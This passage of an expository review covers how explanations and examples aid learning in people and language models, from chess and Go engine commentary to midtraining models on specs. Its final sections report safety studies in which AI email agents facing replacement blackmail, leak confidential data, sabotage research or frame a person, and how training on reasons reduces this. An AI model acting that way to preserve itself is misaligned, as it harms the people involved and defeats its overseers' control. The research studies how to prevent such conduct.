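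Other results seem to contradict DeepSeek. Chung and colleagues found that R1 and other reasoning models improved as the number of examples rose to 128, while Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, got worse. The two findings may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues compared up to three examples with none, whereas the scores Chung and colleagues list for Qwen3-14B start at 16 examples. Wang and colleagues also chose the most similar problems they could find as examples. Chung and colleagues found that similar problems made worse examples than dissimilar ones on reasoning tasks, where two problems can look alike but need different methods.

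Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found that examples or the instruction "Let's think step by step" helped reasoning models in 72% of cases. Examples raised one 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 10.0% to 43.3%. But the models' scores without help are suspiciously low. The smallest model got only 5.7% of grade-school problems right, and the 32-billion-parameter model reconsidered its work an average of 414 times per AIME problem. The examples may have helped by keeping the models from looping endlessly, so the gains are weak evidence that the examples taught any mathematics.

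The benefit also depends on the task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted product reviews into five levels, and 30 examples raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 91.3%. Examples can show a model where a particular set of reviewers drew the line between four stars and five, which it can't work out by reasoning alone.

These results only partly resemble expertise reversal. As with people, examples do less for models that can already solve the problems. But Kalyuga's apprentices outgrew their examples by learning one skill, while most of these comparisons are between models with different training. When examples harm models, the cause seems to be that the models follow them too closely, whereas skilled apprentices lose practice time by studying familiar solutions. Strong models still gain a lot from guidance that contains something new, as GPT-5.5 did from the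 guides. So a model's prior knowledge of the task predicts the benefit of guidance better than its general ability does.

Wang and colleagues found a way to get some benefit from harmful examples. The model first compares the example with the new problem and writes down what carries over, then solves the new problem with the example removed. GPT-4.1's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 34% without examples to 48% with this method. The method resembles a self-explanation prompt because both require the learner to state the lesson. The model also writes more working than it would when answering directly, but the method outperformed other ways of using extra computation.

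### Programs that learn from a tutor

Long before chatbots, researchers built programs that learn from tutoring software as pupils do. The best known are SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner. When such a program doesn't know what to do, the tutor demonstrates the next step, and when it tries a step, the tutor marks it right or wrong. From the demonstrations and feedback, the program infers if-then rules for what to do and when. For example, if the tutor responds to 2x + 1 = 5 by subtracting 1, the rule could be "always subtract 1" or "subtract the number added to the x term". If the program then tries the first rule on 5x + 3 = 13, the tutor marks the step wrong and the program rejects that rule.

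The programs learn from few examples partly because their designers build some skills into them. According to *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2021), an Apprentice Learner starts out able to recognise letters and digits, tell which boxes are next to each other and notice positive or negative feedback. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such programs need a lot of manual preparation and scale poorly to open-ended subjects.

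Within their limits, these simulated learners have reproduced several human results. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) reports that SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner matched the rate at which students' errors fall with practice in dozens of tutored topics, without being fitted to the students' data. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) reports that, across four subjects, the rules SimStudent learned generally predicted students' performance better than hand-written rules.

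The most informative result comes from *Evidence and Theory for why the Best Example-Problem Ratio To Optimize Learning*, in which people remembered facts better after pure practice but learned general skills better when examples were mixed in. Apprentice Learner programs showed the same reversal. They have one process for memorising and another for finding general rules, and examples helped with skills because of the second. *Content Matters*, an earlier version of this work by Rachatasumrit, Carvalho and colleagues, compared programs that forget with programs that don't, and found that the ones that forget were more like people. None of this required an explanation in words, so the experiments show how examples can reveal hidden structure, but not what verbal guidance would add.

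Language models can produce human-like learning curves too. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) had Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o work through 30 topics in a mathematics tutor. They added each attempt and its mark to the prompt, and the models' error rates fell much as those of 192 human learners had. But the weights never changed, and the models had already been trained on more mathematics problems than a person solves in a lifetime. Weitekamp and colleagues suspect that the earlier attempts mostly showed the models where to type each answer and in what order. A researcher could check this by describing the screen layout in the prompt from the start. If the error rate then began low and stayed level, the models had been learning how to fill in the form rather than how to do the mathematics.

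## What can commentary on a game teach a person or a model?

Chess and Go programs can show more about a learner than a mathematics test, which shows only whether the learner got the answer. The best programs play far better than any human and can estimate how much each move helps or hurts a player's chance of winning. Researchers can therefore give someone an explanation, see what they play next, and measure how the explanation affected their playing strength.

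Board games also have plenty of hidden structure. Anyone can see that a rook has moved three squares to the left, but the board doesn't show the plan behind the move or the replies the player has prepared for.

### Novices who explained an endgame

The simplest way to add commentary to a game is to have the learner provide it. In *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding* (2007), de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt tried this with a chess endgame where White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. White can always force checkmate, but only by shrinking the area open to the black king and driving it to the edge of the board. A beginner who knows how the pieces move still has to discover this method.

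In de Bruin's fuller account, *Fostering expert learning strategies in novices*, the 45 participants were psychology students who had never played chess. They learned the basic rules and then studied ten of these endgames, played by a strong chess program. One group only watched. Another predicted each of White's moves before seeing it. The third also predicted each move, but had to say aloud why the program would make it and, when wrong, explain the difference between their move and the program's. Everyone then played five endgames against the program.

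The students who explained the moves checkmated the black king more often than the other two groups. Those who only predicted did no better than those who only watched, so guessing a move and then seeing the right one was not enough. The explainers could take as long as they liked, and the extra time may account for some of their advantage. Nobody told the students the principles, so the experiment can't show whether a teacher's commentary would have worked as well.

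### What Go players learned from engines

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol with moves that surprised professionals. They could study its games but could only guess at the plans behind them. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, showed them its candidate moves for any position, with an estimated chance of winning for each and the sequence of play it predicted would follow.

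Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these two dates to compare learning from actions with learning from analysis. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020, and had Leela Zero grade each one:

gap = chance of winning after Leela Zero's choice − chance of winning after the player's choice

The gap averaged 3.52 percentage points. In each player's first 50 moves, it barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but clearly fell after the release of Leela Zero. Professionals doing military service, who had little access to programs like Leela Zero, showed no similar improvement.

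Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. But Leela Zero also let players analyse any position, including those from their own games, so they got many more examples as well as better ones. The study also used Leela Zero to judge the moves of players who had trained with it. A player who memorised its usual openings would have reduced the gap without understanding them, and the improvement was confined to the early part of the game, where positions are most likely to recur. The soldiers are an imperfect comparison too, because they could play in at most one tournament a month and had little time to study.

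Other analyses also found that professionals improved. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, 2023) found that players at every level learned from a Go program and that less skilled players benefited more. Shin (2023) found that moves nobody had played before became more common and were more often good. Shin's findings suggest that the programs may have helped partly by encouraging professionals to abandon traditional strategies and experiment.

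All of this analysis consisted of moves and numbers rather than sentences. Professionals could interpret it because they already had a rich set of ideas about Go. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) relied on similar knowledge among chess grandmasters. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play, and chose positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters learned the concepts from these positions without any verbal explanation. Like the schoolchildren who compared pairs of algebra solutions, they learned from carefully chosen examples. A beginner looking at the same positions might not notice what they had in common.

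### Concept names and plans

A chess engine's analysis can overwhelm players who are not grandmasters. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested whether a language model could put the analysis into useful words. They used 100 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a clearly best line of play. For each puzzle, the engine Stockfish built a tree of moves by finding the best first move, then the best answer to each of the opponent's three strongest replies, and so on until the puzzle ended. OpenAI's model o3 turned each tree into a short description, and a language model then tried to solve the puzzle with the description in its prompt.

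The test was harder than an ordinary puzzle. After each of the player's moves, the researchers tried the opponent's three strongest replies, found the one the player handled worst, and continued from there. A player who knew only the expected line would therefore get into trouble. At the end, Stockfish measured the player's advantage, c, in hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted it to an estimated chance of winning:

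score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An equal position scores 0.5, an advantage of one pawn about 0.59, and an advantage of five pawns about 0.86. The table gives average scores for o3 and for gpt-oss-120b, a weaker OpenAI model.

| What the player received besides the position | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
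| A text o3 wrote from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A text o3 wrote from the move tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same text after o3 had criticised and revised it | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The move tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own moves | 0.877 | 0.877 |

A plan in words closed three-quarters of the gap between o3's unaided play and Stockfish's, while concept names closed none of it. A player who knows that a puzzle contains a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, must still find which piece should make it, on which square, and what to do if the opponent plays something unexpected. The names did help the weaker model, though Cui and colleagues found that the texts written from them worked partly because o3 had added its own move suggestions.

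These suggestions could be wrong. In one puzzle, Black's correct move was to capture a rook with the king. Given only the concept names, o3 and gpt-oss-120b both recommended an illegal queen capture. Given the move tree, o3 recommended the correct capture but called the rook a knight. A player could have followed this advice successfully and still misunderstood why it worked.

In the research on subgoal labels, a phrase as short as "isolate variable" helped students. Those labels sat beside the steps of a solved problem, so students could see what each label referred to, whereas the concept names in the chess experiment came without any moves. Adding the names to the tree when o3 wrote its descriptions didn't help either (0.793, compared with 0.813), and o3 tended to tack them on instead of using them to summarise the plan.

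Giving a model the names of relevant concepts can still raise people's ratings of its commentary. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, asked five experienced players to rate comments on 50 chess moves. GPT-4o on its own scored 0.36 out of 1 for correctness. It scored 0.43 with an engine's evaluation, and 0.60 with both the evaluation and a list of the concepts most relevant to the move. Comments by members of an online chess forum scored 0.62. The players did not have to use the comments in play, so the ratings can't show whether better commentary makes anyone a better player.

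Revising a plan helped only when the model revising it had enough chess knowledge. For the puzzle with the rook, gpt-oss-120b first recommended the right capture and predicted that Black would come out ahead. After three rounds of self-criticism, it described the same winning position as essentially lost. Across all the puzzles, o3's score fell from 0.795 with gpt-oss-120b's original descriptions to 0.678 with the revised ones.

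### What is gained by using words

Since the raw move tree worked at least as well as the first description of it, the case for words rests partly on length. Suppose a puzzle requires m moves from the player, and the tree covers k replies at each of the opponent's turns. The tree then contains

1 + 2(k + k² + … + k^(m−1))

moves. With three replies, that is 7 moves for a puzzle that requires two moves from the player, and 79 for one that requires four. In one two-move puzzle, going from one reply to five increased the tree from 3 moves to 11, while o3's description only about doubled in length. With six replies, some trees were too long for o3 to read at all. The descriptions generally remained about as useful as the trees, even though o3 sometimes left out branches in longer puzzles.

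The reader's own knowledge also mattered. Cui and colleagues repeated the test with 50 positions from Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly. It scored 0.083 unaided, 0.388 with a plan in words and 0.453 with the move tree, out of a possible 0.651. The tree listed the best moves, so a player who simply looked them up should have come close to the maximum. o3 seems to have treated the tree as a hint and combined it with its own poor judgement, and a clearer explanation won't help much if the player overrules it.

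### Students with advice beside the board

Thirty university students took a similar test with 30 puzzles from Murray Chandler's book *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student attempted ten puzzles unaided, ten with Chandler's printed solution, and ten with a description by o3. The researchers also gave o3 the same puzzles. They scored every attempt twice, once against the opponent's three strongest replies, as before, and once against only the strongest reply.

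| Advice | Students, three replies | Students, one reply | o3, three replies | o3, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 | 0.387 | 0.480 |
| Chandler's solution | 0.531 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.646 |
| o3's description | 0.513 | 0.604 | 0.619 | 0.722 |

With its own description, o3 played the expected line perfectly, scoring the maximum of 0.722. The students gained from both kinds of advice, but less than o3 did. Against three replies, Chandler's words raised the students' score about a third of the way from its unaided level to the maximum, and raised o3's 60% of the way.

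Chandler's solutions did slightly better than o3's when the opponent could vary, and slightly worse when the opponent played the expected reply. Neither difference is large compared with the spread in the students' scores, about 0.12 to 0.13. The texts did differ in style. For one puzzle, Chandler wrote a single sentence recommending a temporary queen sacrifice, after which "White regains the queen with a knight fork". This gives the moves and names the idea behind them. For the same puzzle, o3 went through three possible replies and mistook a knight for a pawn. One student complained about errors of this kind.

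The advice stayed on the screen while the students solved the puzzle, so a student could score full marks by copying the moves without learning anything about forks. The language models also had the advice in their prompts, and their weights did not change. The experiment therefore measures how well a player can follow advice about one position. Measuring learning would require taking the advice away and giving the players new puzzles that depend on the same idea.

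### Why practice with a score was not enough

Training is one way to make a model retain what it learns from commentary, and researchers have long wanted to train models on chess books and commentary. In *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)*, Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro (2024) trained a model to tell from a textbook's sentences whether to play or avoid a move. They also describe SentiMate, a 2019 program that judged moves by the tone of online comments. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 Go games with comments, but used them to study existing programs and left training on the comments to future work.

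In 2025, Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on chess puzzles, giving it a point for each correct move but no explanations. This produced no meaningful improvement, according to Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. The result suggests that a model may need commentary even in chess, where a program can check every move.

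The likely reason is that the models almost never found the right move. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the average. If every attempt scores zero, they all equal the average, and the training program has nothing to reinforce. Suppose a model solves a puzzle with probability p and makes eight attempts. The probability of at least one success is

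1 − (1 − p)⁸.

When p is 0.001, fewer than 1% of puzzles teach the model anything. When p is 0.4, 98% do. A model therefore needs some skill before training on a score can improve it. Hwang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model before the reinforcement learning, again without success. Tang and colleagues blame a shortage of good material, since written chess analysis rarely explains the reasoning step by step.

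### C1: explanations written around an engine's answers

Tang and colleagues therefore generated the missing analysis. Stockfish found the best line of play for each of about 39,000 puzzles, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote four to ten sentences of reasoning that led to it. The researchers gave Gemini the solution and hints about the puzzle's theme and difficulty, but told it to write as if it were working out the answer itself. They wanted the text to show how a player could arrive at the move, and feared that an ordinary explanation would only justify a move already chosen.

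They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the puzzles and the reasoning, without the hints. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on different puzzles, giving it a point only when its move matched Stockfish's. The finished model is called C1. The model's accuracy at finding the first move in 900 new puzzles rose from near zero to 40.9% after fine-tuning and 48.1% after reinforcement learning. Gemini-3-Flash scored 40.8% on the same test, and GPT-5 scored 76.7%. C1 wrote an average of 178 tokens per puzzle, while Gemini-3-Flash wrote more than 6,000.

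C1 did better than Gemini, the model that wrote its training material. This is less surprising given that Gemini had Stockfish's answers when it wrote the material but not when it was tested. Fine-tuning brought C1 level with Gemini, and the further improvement came from practice scored against Stockfish.

The researchers varied the training material to find out what mattered. They ran most of these tests with about 8,000 puzzles.

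| Training material for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8,000 puzzles, standard explanations | 20.1% |
| The same, with several candidate lines from Stockfish given to Gemini | 17.6% |
| The same, without hints about the theme | 17.3% |
| The same, without the instruction to pretend not to know the answer | 16.3% |
| 16,000 puzzles, standard explanations | 29.7% |
| 39,000 puzzles, standard explanations | 40.9% |

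Better explanations helped a little. The instruction to pretend made a difference of 3.8 percentage points, only about twice what chance could easily produce with 900 test puzzles. The hints about themes made a similar difference, so concept names that are little help to a player may be some help to a writer who also has the moves. The student also did better when trained on explanations by the stronger Gemini-3-Pro, reaching 22.8% accuracy from 8,000 puzzles. But the number of puzzles had a much larger effect, and each additional puzzle added one of Stockfish's answers as well as an explanation.

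All of these runs compare one kind of explanation with another. Tang and colleagues don't report training the same model on the same puzzles with Stockfish's moves alone, so it is unclear whether the explanations were essential or C1 learned mostly from 39,000 correct answers.

The reinforcement learning stage also depended on good answers. It raised accuracy on beginners' puzzles from 51% to 65%, but accuracy on the hardest puzzles fell from 26% to 22%, which could be chance with only 100 puzzles at each level. Tang and colleagues suspect that Gemini's explanations of hard puzzles often missed the real reason for a move. Practice was less effective when C1 could earn half a point for getting one of a move's two squares right, and its accuracy fell slightly to 39.3%.

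### QUEEN: explanations that look ahead

Solving puzzles is only part of playing chess. Another group, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), entered C1 in full games against eight chess engines, and it lost all 32. Their paper, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, introduces QUEEN, a model that plays at about the level of a grandmaster and writes an explanation with each move.

QUEEN connects SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters, to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. That network plays at a nearly superhuman level even without searching ahead. Connecting layers, which start out untrained, give the language model access to the numbers inside Leela's network at each stage of the calculation, rather than giving it Leela's choice of move as text.

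The training then had three stages:

1. **Questions about the board.** The model learned to answer questions such as which pieces stand on a given line, which moves are legal, and what would attack a square after a certain sequence of moves. Only the connecting layers and the new tokens for squares and pieces changed during this stage. By the end, the model answered more than 96% of even the hardest type correctly.
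2. **Examples of explanations.** OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol explained 15,000 positions. After removing explanations that recommended illegal or poor moves, the researchers fine-tuned the model on most of the remaining 8,602.
3. **Looking ahead.** The model explained a position and named three promising moves. It then explained the position that would follow each move. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combined these three explanations into a new explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. The researchers repeated this stage seven times.

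The last stage adapts a standard method for calculating the value of a position. If V is the chance of winning for the player whose turn it is, then

V(position) = the largest value of 1 − V(position after a move), over all legal moves.

A move is good if it leaves the opponent in a bad position. AlphaZero improved by searching ahead for better moves and evaluations, then training its network to produce them without searching. QUEEN does something similar with text. If the explanation of a later position shows that a tempting move loses a rook, the new explanation can include that warning one move earlier.

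Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a player with a 200-point lead should average 0.76. QUEEN was rated 1782 after the second stage and 2697 after seven rounds of looking ahead. On the same tests, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on Lichess.

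Each rating is based on only 32 games, so it can easily be off by about 60 points. This may be why QUEEN appeared to get worse in one round, falling from 2539 to 2434. The total gain of 915 points is far too large to be due to chance.

### How much did QUEEN's words contribute?

The Leela network was essential. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares, but kept the questions and GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations, the model lost every game. It avoided a mistake on the first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version with Leela. They tested this before the rounds of looking ahead, so they can't rule out that the text-only version would have improved later. But a few thousand good explanations clearly did not teach the model to play well when it had to learn the game from text.

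A model that had Leela's network but skipped the questions about the board also lost every game, and avoided a first-move mistake in only 1.3% of the puzzles. The questions connected Leela's internal numbers to words such as "bishop" and "attack", and without that connection the model could not make sense of the explanations that followed. This resembles the suggestion that students of stone toolmaking should learn the names of a core's parts before an instructor tries to teach them by speech alone. The comparison is loose, because a student who doesn't know which part of the core is the platform can still see the stone, whereas a model without the questions could hardly tell what was on the board.

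Much of the teaching also came from Stockfish. When all three of QUEEN's candidate moves were mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaced the worst of them. Stockfish detected mistakes in the later positions so that the training program could look for an easier place to start. It also rejected new explanations whose line of play was worse than the old explanation's, and its numerical evaluation replaced QUEEN's in the training text. The improvement from 1782 to 2697 therefore did not come only from a model discussing chess with itself.

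Another comparison suggests that well-written prose didn't matter much. The researchers replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with text that a program assembled from templates. The program searched several lines of play with Stockfish, added tempting mistakes that a human might make, explained why they failed, and filled in stock phrases about features of the position. The table shows the ratings for the rounds in which both versions played.

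| Stage | Began with GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations | Began with templates |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking ahead | 1782 | 2115 |
| After one round | 2024 | 2432 |
| After two rounds | 2187 | 2476 |
| After three rounds | 2346 | 2497 |

The model started better with the templates than with GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations, and it was still ahead three rounds later. The templates drew on Stockfish's search, while GPT-5.6-Sol had to analyse the positions itself, so the two sets of explanations differed in their chess analysis as well as their style. This suggests that accurate analysis in clumsy language teaches more than weaker analysis in good language.

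QUEEN's own explanations support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as a judge, gave them 3.51 out of 5 for considering sensible alternatives and important lines, the same score it gave its own. But it gave QUEEN's only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly and avoiding invented details, compared with 3.61 for its own. The judge may favour its own way of writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN is weak in this area and think that it passes on false descriptions from one round of training to the next. Because QUEEN can recommend a grandmaster's move while misdescribing the idea behind it, students have more reason to trust its moves than its explanations.

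The researchers checked whether QUEEN copies Leela's choice and makes up a reason afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This makes exact copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning led to the choice, because small random variations could also lead to many different choices when several moves are about equally good.

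### What gets lost when an engine's output becomes text

Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, made a cleaner comparison between words and an engine's internal state. They trained two versions of a language model to use a Leela network as a tool. For each position queried, both versions received a text list of the engine's top moves, with a probability and an evaluation for each. One version also received 32 tokens' worth of numbers derived from the engine's internal state. The six tasks included imitating human players, estimating how interesting a puzzle is, and writing commentary.

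The version with the internal state did better on every task throughout training, and it kept its advantage when the researchers increased the language model from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. The version with only text tended to follow the engine's top move whatever the task. Harini and colleagues call the loss "verbalization debt" and regard it as a basic limit on describing an engine's knowledge in words.

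Harini and colleagues have shown that their text summary omits useful information, but not that the information is impossible to put into words. The text listed moves and numbers, roughly what Go professionals saw on the screen with Leela Zero, and did not mention threats, plans or the king's safety. A fuller explanation might have recovered some of the loss, just as interviewers got surgeons to describe steps they had left out of their lessons.

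Large amounts of data can also make explanations unnecessary for strong play. DeepMind researchers trained a network on 10 million games with Stockfish's evaluations of the moves and no commentary. Bhaskar and colleagues class it among engines capable of nearly superhuman play. The open question for chess is therefore whether explanations let a model learn the same thing from fewer games or apply it more widely.

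A researcher could answer this by training copies of one small model on the same 39,000 puzzles. One copy would see only the best move, another the line of play that justifies it, and a third that line with an explanation. The line and the explanation should come before the move and have similar lengths in tokens, because a model does more computation when it writes more text before answering. If the third copy did best on new puzzles and in full games, the explanation would account for its advantage.

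## Do stated reasons change what a model learns from the same examples?

In the chess experiments, better explanations usually came with better moves, so it is hard to tell what the explanations contributed. A cleaner test gives two copies of a model the same examples but different reasons for them. If the copies then behave differently in new situations, the reasons must have caused the difference. Researchers have run several tests close to this, most of them in 2026, usually to find out whether reasons can make AI systems behave better.

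### When two rules fit the same examples

The trainee at the faulty instrument panel could account for the expert's repair with three separate rules or with one joint rule. Bayes' rule describes how a learner should weigh them. Let h be a possible rule, D the demonstrations and E an explanation. Then

P(h | D, E) ∝ P(D | h) × P(h | E).

P(D | h) is the probability that the expert would have acted this way if the rule were true. P(h | E) is the learner's prior, the probability of the rule given the explanation but before the demonstrations. The learner multiplies the two for each rule, then scales the results so they add up to 1. This version assumes an explanation can make a rule more or less plausible but doesn't change what the rule predicts.

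Suppose the trainee starts out 80% sure of the separate rules and 20% sure of the joint rule. Both predict the expert's actions perfectly, so the demonstration doesn't change these probabilities, and neither would ten more repairs with the same three symptoms. But if the expert says "it's the three together that matter", the trainee's prior for the joint rule might rise to 90%, and the same demonstrations would leave it there.

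A few examples that fit a different rule better can outweigh the explanation. Suppose the expert next handles the panel with the overheating alarm in a way that is 95% likely under the separate rules and 5% likely under the joint rule. One such repair lowers the probability of the joint rule from 90% to 32%, and a second lowers it to about 2%. If models learn in roughly this way, reasons should matter a lot when the examples are ambiguous, and much less once a few examples fit another rule better.

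A neural network's earlier training works much like a prior, although the network doesn't carry out this calculation. Many settings of its weights can fit the same examples, and the earlier training affects which one it ends up with.

### The odd one out

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran the first clear test of this idea in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks, called agents, to move around a simulated room and pick out the odd object. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which rule it had learned.

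Agents that trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature for them to learn. Other agents also had to predict short explanations during training that mentioned only one feature. More than 85% of the time, those agents chose by the feature in their explanations, whether it was colour, shape or texture. The rewards were the same for every agent, and none of them saw any text during the test. Learning to predict explanations changed what these agents did, although a model can also get better at predicting an explanation without acting on it.

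The texts had to be relevant to help. In related tasks, agents that predicted texts chosen at random learned no better than agents without texts, and texts about what the agent had just done helped more than texts about the room in general. Showing agents the texts without asking them to predict the texts did not help, probably because a network can easily ignore an input.

These texts were closer to labels than to reasons, since they named a feature and sometimes indicated whether the agent's choice was right. The experiment shows that words can determine which of several rules a network learns, perhaps by directing its attention to one feature, but it doesn't show that reasons work better than labels. The agents also started with no knowledge of language and learned what the words meant through many repetitions, whereas a language model can already read.

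### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. The researchers had one language model write many realistic documents discussing a spec. They then trained a second model on these documents, a middle stage called midtraining, before fine-tuning it on conversations.

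Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by a fondness for affordable things. The other explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

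There are two ways to explain this. The documents may have changed what the model learned from the cheese, as the formula suggests, or they may have taught the values directly, with the cheese adding nothing. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two by training six models with the documents, the conversations, both or neither. If T measures how strongly a model shows the value in new areas, the effect that comes only from combining them is

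T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were not significantly different from zero. In the Llama model, the combined effect was 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the Nemo model, it was 0.01 for American values and 0.20 for affordability. Documents can therefore change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but in models of this size the effect is small and unreliable. They trained each version only once, so some of the inconsistency may be chance.

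### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

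In each fine-tuning conversation, a model answered one message in line with the spec, after reasoning about it. The conversations contained no email tools or threats of replacement. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions. The columns marked "retested" show what Baines and colleagues found when they tested the trained models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported by Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
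|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The result for Qwen2.5 held up well, with a large reduction from 48% to 3%. For Qwen3, the conversations had already removed most of the harmful behaviour, and in the retest the documents lowered it by only 3 more percentage points.

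More conversations could also make up for missing documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents the same. The documents helped at every size, and Qwen2.5 needed only about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach a given result if it was trained on the documents first. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, with almost no harmful actions either way. We would expect this if a larger set of examples rules out more of the alternatives. The test may also have become too easy to show any remaining difference.

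### Rules with and without reasons

OpenAI's spec for its models relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on values and judgement. A model trained on the reason for a rule may be able to work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't cover. But values can be vague, and detailed rules leave less room for interpretation.

Li and colleagues compared the approaches using three specs that shared the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were about the same length, and the amounts of training text were equal, so neither had an advantage in length.

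Both longer specs reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. Reasons had an advantage over subrules on one problem, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. With bare rules, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules lowered the figures to 12% and 2%, and reasons to 2% and 0%.

This is some of the best evidence that the content of reasons matters, because the comparison holds the rules and the amount of text constant. It also suggests that reasons help because a rule is harder to twist into an excuse for harm if you know what it is meant to prevent. But the subrules helped too, so a developer who can foresee the difficult cases could get much of the benefit by listing them.

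### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic used related methods on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which Claude resisted very similar temptations, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then had Claude write new responses under an additional instruction. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses. These discussed ethics and values more, and training on them lowered the rate to about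 3%. Since Claude resisted the temptation in both sets of examples, the researchers concluded that the reasons mattered more than the actions.

In an even more efficient set of examples, people asked Claude for advice about their own dilemmas, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Claude itself faced no temptation. In one example, a security specialist at an electricity grid asks how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and explains what the grid's managers should find out before they decide. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

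To make this set, the researchers had Claude write a question, revise it, and answer it. Claude then reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Models trained on this set took harmful actions about 1% of the time. The rate was 2% when the researchers skipped revising the questions, a difference that could be chance, and 19% when they skipped rewriting the answers, which is hardly better than with no extra training.

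Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was that safety training had covered ordinary conversations but not agents with tools, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Two results fit this idea. In one test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In the formula's terms, the documents and stories changed the model's prior about how an AI behaves.

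### Better reasons or better writing?

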